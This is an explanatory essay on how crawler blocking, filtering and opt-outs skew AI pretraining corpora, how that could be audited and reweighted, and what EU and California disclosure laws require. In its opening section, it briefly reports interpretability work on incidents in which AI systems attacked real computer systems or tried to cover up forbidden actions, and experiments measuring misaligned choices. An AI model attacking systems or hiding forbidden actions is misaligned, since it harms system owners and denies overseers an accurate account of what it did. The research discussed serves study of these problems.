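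The documents and stories are the most relevant to the question of corpora because they resemble pretraining text. Their benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Fiction about good AIs helped here, although it did little in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. Their models may have been too small to apply lessons from everyday stories to high-stakes choices, or Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they explained the characters' reasons.

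Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less optimistic account from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team now investigates incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that models fall back on pretraining where safety training is missing, the corpus matters in more situations when alignment training has only narrow effects.

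### How the experiments compare with changes on the web

The experimental changes aren't always larger than the measured changes in web text, but they are much more concentrated.

| Change | Size |
|---|---|
| Experiment: filtering out text about AI | 9.3% of pretraining text removed |
| Experiment: adding synthetic documents about AI | About 1% of training text |
| Experiment: adding 4chan text | Up to 25% of the corpus |
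| Web: removing sites that opted out of AI crawling from FineWeb-Edu | 8% of tokens removed |
| Web: outlets with high factual ratings in FineWeb, 2020 to 2025 | From 0.46% to 0.26% of tokens |
| Web: sites with partisan audiences in FineWeb, 2020 to 2025 | From 27.7% to 31.0% of tokens |
| Web: independent state media, such as the BBC, in English pages, 2013 to 2025 | From 0.22% to about 0.01% of pages |

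Filtering out text about AI and honoring opt-outs removed about the same amount of text. But the filter removed most of the text about AI, which was the subject of the test, while the opt-outs removed text on many subjects and barely changed the mix of topics. The share of the whole corpus removed is therefore a poor guide to the effect on a model's answers, and the share removed on a particular subject is probably a better one.

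By that measure, selection on the web could matter a lot for narrow subjects. The aligned documents came to about two million tokens for each matching question, but a keyword search for one Supreme Court case about lethal injection found only 206 documents in all of Dolma. If a few large newspapers had supplied half of those and then blocked crawlers, most of what a future model learns about the case could change. Nobody has tested whether the model's opinion of the case would change too.

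Dividing an effect measured in these experiments by ten doesn't predict what a tenth of the text would do. Tice and colleagues found that 1% of aligned documents lowered misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, while 1% of misaligned documents raised them by only 6. The effect of 4chan text reversed as the amount grew.

Selection on the web also differs in timing, because it mostly affects the bulk of pretraining, where synthetic documents had less influence per token. But developers often save their preferred sources for the end, so losing a newspaper from that final mixture might matter more than losing one from the general crawl.

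The models in these experiments were also small, and the experiments that altered a corpus used mostly English text. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining may have a stronger lasting influence on larger models. But leading developers do far more post-training than these researchers did, and some of it teaches models to stay neutral on politics. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

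A direct test would be to train models on two versions of the same crawl, one with the outlets that now block crawlers and one without them. The models would then receive identical post-training and answer the same policy questions. Fan and colleagues trained models on FineWeb-Edu with and without opted-out sites, but they tested only knowledge and reasoning. Their models were also small and might give too many invalid answers to political questions, as Pythia did.

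Models the size of those in *Alignment Pretraining* cost about $35,000 each to train, so three runs of each of the two versions would cost about $210,000. Repeated runs are needed because even two models trained on the same text can give different answers. If the two versions differed no more than repeated runs of one version did, the blocking would have changed the corpus without measurably changing the models' political leanings.

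## Whether a corpus's make-up is a value choice, and how it could be audited

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, mostly concerns post-training. The case for extending it to the pretraining corpus rests on five premises:

1. Upstream selection favors some people, subjects and stances over others.
2. Developers inherit the result when they collect or download web text.
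3. Nobody has checked what they inherit.
4. The make-up of a corpus still affects a model's conduct after post-training.
5. Developers could change it at a cost they can bear.

If all five are true, a developer who trains on the web as it stands is making a decision about values by default.

### Do the premises hold?

Upstream selection clearly favors some text. Neutral news outlets block OpenAI's crawler far more often than partisan ones, and independent state broadcasters have almost vanished from recent English crawls, while government-controlled ones have not. The evidence on moderation and advertising is thinner. Nobody has tracked whether a banned community's text ends up in a crawl, or shown that newspapers write less about subjects that advertisers avoid. The known effects don't all favor the same political side. Left-leaning news outlets block crawlers more often than right-leaning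 ones, yet left-leaning documents are more common in the open corpora that researchers have examined. Upstream selection therefore skews the text on particular subjects and in particular languages, but the evidence doesn't show that the crawlable web favors one side overall.

Developers only partly inherit the mix. They can't train on a page that nobody fetched, but they decide what to do with the rest, and some of their decisions filter it further. OpenAI writes in its summary for GPT-6 Astra that it takes steps to apply opt-outs to public web datasets, including robots.txt rules aimed at its crawler, GPTBot. A newspaper that allows Common Crawl's crawler and blocks GPTBot could therefore be in Common Crawl's archive but missing from OpenAI's copy. OpenAI doesn't say whether it applies current rules to old pages. If it does, its copy also lacks articles archived before the newspaper blocked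 GPTBot.

Researchers have audited C4, FineWeb, Dolma and other open corpora for dialect, geography, politics and state media. No published audit separates upstream selection from filtering in the corpus of a leading commercial model, though companies may have done one privately. Bender, Gebru and colleagues described part of this problem in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) as "documentation debt", which builds up when a dataset is both undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting no more text than the budget would cover. It is hard to see how anyone could meet that standard with ten trillion tokens. Baack asks only for consistent documentation, including an overview of the regions that the text comes from.

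The premise about conduct is the weakest. Experiments with synthetic documents about AI show that the effects of a difference in pretraining text can persist after post-training. But no experiment has tested the changes that blocking, bans or advertising make to a corpus, and those changes are usually spread over many subjects.

The cost of changing a corpus depends on what needs changing. Developers already choose how often to draw on each source, so giving more weight to text they have costs almost nothing. Getting text they don't have may require an expensive license, and they can't license articles that were never written.

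Together, the premises support measuring a corpus more strongly than correcting it. A developer would need to know that a skew affects the model's behavior before spending much to remove it, and would learn this from an audit.

### Can there be a choice if nobody chose?

There is no sign that anyone at Google wanted C4's word list to remove African American English, so it is a stretch to call that removal a choice. But Dodge and colleagues published the removal rates in 2021. Any developer who has picked C4 since then could have read them, and one who read them and used C4 anyway accepted the loss. On this view, the make-up of a corpus becomes a value choice once a developer can learn about it and act on it. Audits therefore make developers responsible for the problems they uncover, which may be one reason for a company to avoid them.

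Some scholars of the politics of datasets think a corpus's make-up can be a value choice even if nobody made it consciously. Baack follows Denton and colleagues (2020) in studying the histories, values and norms built into a dataset, and quotes the media scholar Luke Munn's view that infrastructures "privilege certain logics and then operationalize them". Common Crawl's founder, Gil Elbaz, described his ambition as building "neutral data companies", but its crawler gives priority to sites that other sites already link to. Baack thinks Common Crawl should acknowledge that this isn't neutral.

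This approach is good at finding value judgments in technical defaults but less helpful for deciding who should be held responsible for them. A newspaper that protects its subscriptions, an engineer who wants less spam and a developer who honors opt-outs can each act reasonably and still produce a lopsided corpus together. The case for holding the developer responsible is strongest, because only the developer sees the whole mix and decides to train on it.

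### Skewed compared with what?

Baack also argues that no version of Common Crawl could be neutral. Even a complete crawl wouldn't represent everyone, because people differ so much in their access to the web and their prominence on it. This seems to leave an auditor with no baseline for measuring skew.

An auditor only needs a stated reference that other people can dispute, though, not a neutral corpus. Suppose fishing crews wrote 10% of the passages about fishing quotas in a corpus. Compared with everything published on the subject, of which they wrote 20%, they have half their share. Compared with the people whose income depends on the quotas, 80% of whom are crew, they have an eighth of their share. Compared with scientific papers on fish stocks, none of which they wrote, they have too much. All three comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things. A developer building a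 tool for fisheries scientists might sensibly choose the papers, while one building a general assistant would have trouble defending that choice to the crews.

### Does the inherited mix still matter?

Developers now filter web text heavily and add a lot of text written by models. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that wrote synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. It also used specialized models, partly to add text on subjects and in languages that have little of it. If web text is now a small part of the training data, its original proportions may not matter much.

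Synthetic text can dilute a skew in web text, but only if it is more balanced than the web text. Suppose web text makes up 60% of a corpus, and a minority view takes up 30% of that text. If the remaining 40% of the corpus is synthetic text split evenly between the two views, the minority view's overall share rises to 38%. If the models that wrote the synthetic text learned the same 30–70 split and reproduce it, the share stays at 30% however much of their text is added. In a language with few pages online, synthetic text may fill a gap with opinions that no speaker of the language expressed.

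This objection is the hardest for outsiders to settle, because the leading companies don't publish the proportions of web and synthetic text in their corpora. An internal audit could settle it fairly quickly.

### Is post-training the better place to set values?

Alignment researchers have mixed evidence on whether post-training can correct the values a model learns from its corpus. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic nearly eliminated misaligned actions in their tests by training on a small amount of ethical advice, which is far easier than rebuilding a corpus. But Tice and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about well-behaved AIs lasted through post-training, and Lindsey, also at Anthropic, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly.

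Post-training is the better tool for deciding how an assistant should act, such as whether it should deceive its user or take sides on abortion, because a developer can state the aim, test for it and revise it within weeks. But it is a poor way to supply what a corpus lacks. If the fishing crews' forum has disappeared, a model trained to present both sides of the quota debate can give the crews' case only as officials and journalists described it, so its answer may sound fair but leave out the crews' best argument.

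The two stages can also work together. Baack notes a proposal to keep toxic text in the corpus so that models learn to recognize and avoid it, and suggests that developers who do this label the text. Developers could label propaganda in the same way. Tilde deleted whole topics from its Russian text, but a developer who labeled state media instead could keep both the state media and the dissent on those topics.

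### Who should decide whose views count?

Developers already set the filters and weights that shape a training corpus. A company that can use them to raise the share of newspapers missing from it can also raise the share of its owner's opinions, and users would have trouble noticing. Using this power deliberately for political balance could be worse than neglecting the problem, because thousands of publishers act for different reasons and some of their decisions offset one another, while one company's corrections would all push in the direction it wanted.

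As a partial safeguard, a developer could give an outlet more weight when crawlers can reach few outlets like it, whatever it publishes, and disclose that rule. This still requires judgment, since someone has to decide which outlets are alike. The rule will balance whatever trait the developer uses to group them, such as political leaning or region.

To spread power more widely, Baack proposes that independent organizations publish several filtered versions of Common Crawl for different cultural settings and keep them up to date. Developers could then pick a version whose filtering decisions had been publicly explained. These organizations would need funding, and the most likely donors are the AI companies.

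A publisher that blocks crawlers has usually decided that it doesn't want AI companies to use its work for free. Giving similar outlets more weight respects that decision, but it also uses those outlets to represent a publisher that never consented to this.

### The steps of an audit

An audit of upstream selection could proceed as follows:

1. Record the source of every document: its address, the date of capture, the crawl or license that supplied it, and how often training drew on it. Keep the same record for documents that the filters rejected.
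2. Start from a list of sites that somebody compiled without the crawler, such as a national register of newspapers. For each group on the list, estimate what share of its text stayed online, what share of that was open to crawlers, and so on through fetching and filtering.
3. Name a reference population and compare each group's share of the corpus with its share of the reference.
4. Train several small models on the corpus as it is and several more on a reweighted version.
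5. Give all the models the same post-training, then question them on the subjects whose text changed most. Compare the gap between the two versions with the gaps between repeated runs of one version.

Some of the records an audit needs already exist. FineWeb-Edu stores the web address and collection date of every passage, which let Bouchaud and Ramaciotti check its sources against current robots.txt files. The estimate for the first stage, whether people write something at all, will often have to stay blank. That is better than entering 100%, which would treat self-censored text as if nobody had wanted to write it.

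Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also made a comparison like the one in step 3, between a random sample of a billion tokens from a 2025 Common Crawl release and the million websites that Chrome users visit most, which account for 95% of page loads in that browser. The sample had less adult content and more German, but otherwise its subjects and languages were similar to those of the popular sites. This is reassuring about the crawl's overall mix of subjects and languages, but it isn't evidence about viewpoint, because blocking rates differ so much between news outlets. A corpus could keep the same amount of political news while the newspapers supplying it changed completely.

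Their figures also show that an audit's result can depend heavily on the reference it uses. Adult sites make up 20.3% of the thousand most visited websites but 3.7% of the million most visited. A corpus with 10% adult content would have about half the share in the first list and almost three times the share in the second. The Chrome list is also a poor reference for Chinese, since few people in China use the browser. An auditor should therefore try at least two references and report whether the result changes.

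The training runs are the only part of the audit that tests how models behave, and also the easiest part to misread. Larger models might show a difference even if small ones don't, because they retain more of their training text. The auditor should fix the questions and the threshold for a meaningful difference before training starts, because with enough political questions, some gap will turn up by chance.

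### Reweighting by the chance of access

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers who know which sites allow crawling could adjust their sampling to keep a corpus representative. Survey statisticians have a standard method for this, inverse-probability weighting. If a person or page had a probability *π* of getting into the sample, it receives a weight of:

*w* = 1 ÷ *π*

A page with a one-in-four chance counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar pages that didn't get in.

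Suppose groups A and B each publish 1,000 articles of the same length. A crawler can reach 40% of A's and 80% of B's.

| Group | Published | Access rate | Crawled | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.4 | 400 | 2.5 | 1,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 | 1.25 | 1,000 |

Weighting raises A's share of the corpus from a third to a half, which was its share before the crawl. Only the ratio of the weights matters in a training run of fixed length, so the developer uses each of A's articles twice as often as each of B's. The rates at which neutral and right-leaning news outlets block GPTBot would give them weights of about 2.4 and 1.04, respectively.

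The method recovers the amount of text in each group, but it recovers the group's opinions only if the articles a crawler can reach resemble the ones it can't. Suppose half of A's 1,000 articles support a new tax. Large newspapers wrote the 600 blocked articles, and 400 of those support it. Small newspapers wrote the 400 open ones, and only 100 of those do. Weighting restores A's share of the corpus to the full 1,000 articles, but only 250 of them support the tax, half the original number. Separate weights for large and small newspapers would help if some of the large ones were open.

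A mistaken access rate also distorts the make-up of the corpus. If the developer thinks A's rate is 0.5, the weight falls to 2, and A ends up with 44% of the corpus instead of 50%. A developer who relied on robots.txt files could easily make this mistake, because many sites block crawlers in other ways.

Repeating articles has drawbacks too. The effective size of a weighted sample is commonly calculated as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. By this formula, the 1,200 crawled articles are equivalent to about 1,067 equally weighted ones. That loss is small, but if a crawler could reach only ten of a group's 1,000 articles, each would need a weight of 100. A model that sees ten articles a hundred times may memorize them without learning much about the other 990. A developer could cap the weight at 10, which would avoid the worst repetition but restore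 only a tenth of the group's text.

The method fails completely when the access rate is zero. Suppose a third group, C, published 500 articles on a site that blocks every crawler, bringing the total to 2,500. C wrote 20% of the articles, but its weight would be 1 divided by 0, which is undefined, and the corpus has no pages from C to weight. C's share stays at zero however the developer reweights A and B. The corrected corpus may even look more trustworthy than the original, because A and B are now balanced.

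An auditor would notice that C is missing only by starting from a list made outside the crawl. The developer would then need to obtain C's text, by licensing it, using older captures or asking C's members for it, rather than correct for the gap statistically. A developer could have a model write articles in C's style, but they would contain other people's impressions of C.

### What developers must disclose in Europe

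Outsiders can't carry out most of this audit without information from developers, and two laws now require developers to disclose some of it. In the European Union, developers must summarize their training content using a template meant to set a "common minimal baseline" for public information, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began in August 2025.

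The form is six pages long, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. It covers the model, the size of its training data, the sources of that data (public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else), and the handling of opt-outs and illegal content. The law requires this summary mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and calls for it to be comprehensive rather than technically detailed.

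The most useful question for an audit is about crawled websites. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, companies must list the top 10% of domain names by how much content they took from each, and small firms have a lighter duty. OpenAI listed kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". Google (2026) listed only sectors for Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI also gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. Most publishers that block AI crawlers began after August 2023, so an auditor would find it useful to know what share of the pages was collected before then, but the date range doesn't show this.

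The AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness. By early December 2026, it had given GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. The Swiss model Apertus received an A and an A+, and two models from the startup Pleias received A+ for both. Developers evidently can give detailed answers, though Pleias and the developers of Apertus have less to lose by doing so. The lab also notes that the EU's AI Office, which can seek fines, is investigating compliance.

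### What developers must disclose in California

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers generative AI systems released to the public since January 2022. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, lists the 12 topics a developer must address in a "high-level summary". They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, how and why the developer cleaned the data, when it collected and first used the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The law doesn't define how much detail the summary needs.

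In December 2025, xAI sued, arguing that the law forces it to speak and to give away trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block enforcement while the case proceeds. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The duty to publish remains in force for now. AB 2013 sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

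Part of California's defense is that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases might come from. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that several AI researchers supported the state in July, arguing that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. The published summaries don't help much. Goodwin found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had named a specific dataset. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists broad categories such as public data, partners' data and synthetic data, and gives the size as "trillions of tokens". Both companies have since named Common Crawl in their European summaries, so the EU has obtained more on that point.

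Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* examines each answer in the disclosure. Anthropic describes its datasets as containing "billions of tokens", although Meta had already trained a model on 15 trillion in 2024. For collection dates, Anthropic refers readers to documents about each model, but Johnston couldn't find the dates in the Claude Opus 4.7 document. The list of sources doesn't mention the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned, unless they count as data from commercial suppliers. Books matter to an audit because they reach a corpus without passing through a crawler, a robots.txt file or an ad auction. Johnston still thinks the disclosure may be the best among Anthropic and its peers.

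### Would any of this reveal upstream selection?

Even complete disclosures under both laws would reveal only a little about upstream selection, because the laws cover text that a company used and upstream selection mostly affects text that the company never had. A newspaper may be missing from a list of domains because it blocked the crawler, closed down, failed a filter or fell outside the top 10%. California requires developers to explain how they cleaned their data, which covers only the last of the six stages between writer and corpus.

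A properly completed European form would still be an advance. With a list of domains, researchers could look up each missing newspaper's old robots.txt files and see whether the paper was blocking the company's crawler at the time. The list would be less informative about small sites, which link-based crawling tends to miss. It also covers only a company's own crawling. If the company also took text from Common Crawl, outsiders would need the names of the releases it used, which it could give in one line. They could then look up in the public index what those releases contained before filtering.

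An auditor would also need the company's internal figures for each group of sites: how many pages it collected, how many were left after opt-outs and after filters, and how many times they were used in training. xAI argues that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. That concern is reasonable for a list of obscure but valuable websites. It is much less convincing for totals by language, region or type of news outlet, and a company could give the more sensitive figures to a regulator in confidence.

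The Apertus team has already published one such figure, the share of its English tokens that opt-outs removed. Breaking that share down by type of site would show whose text the opt-outs removed, which neither law requires anyone to disclose.
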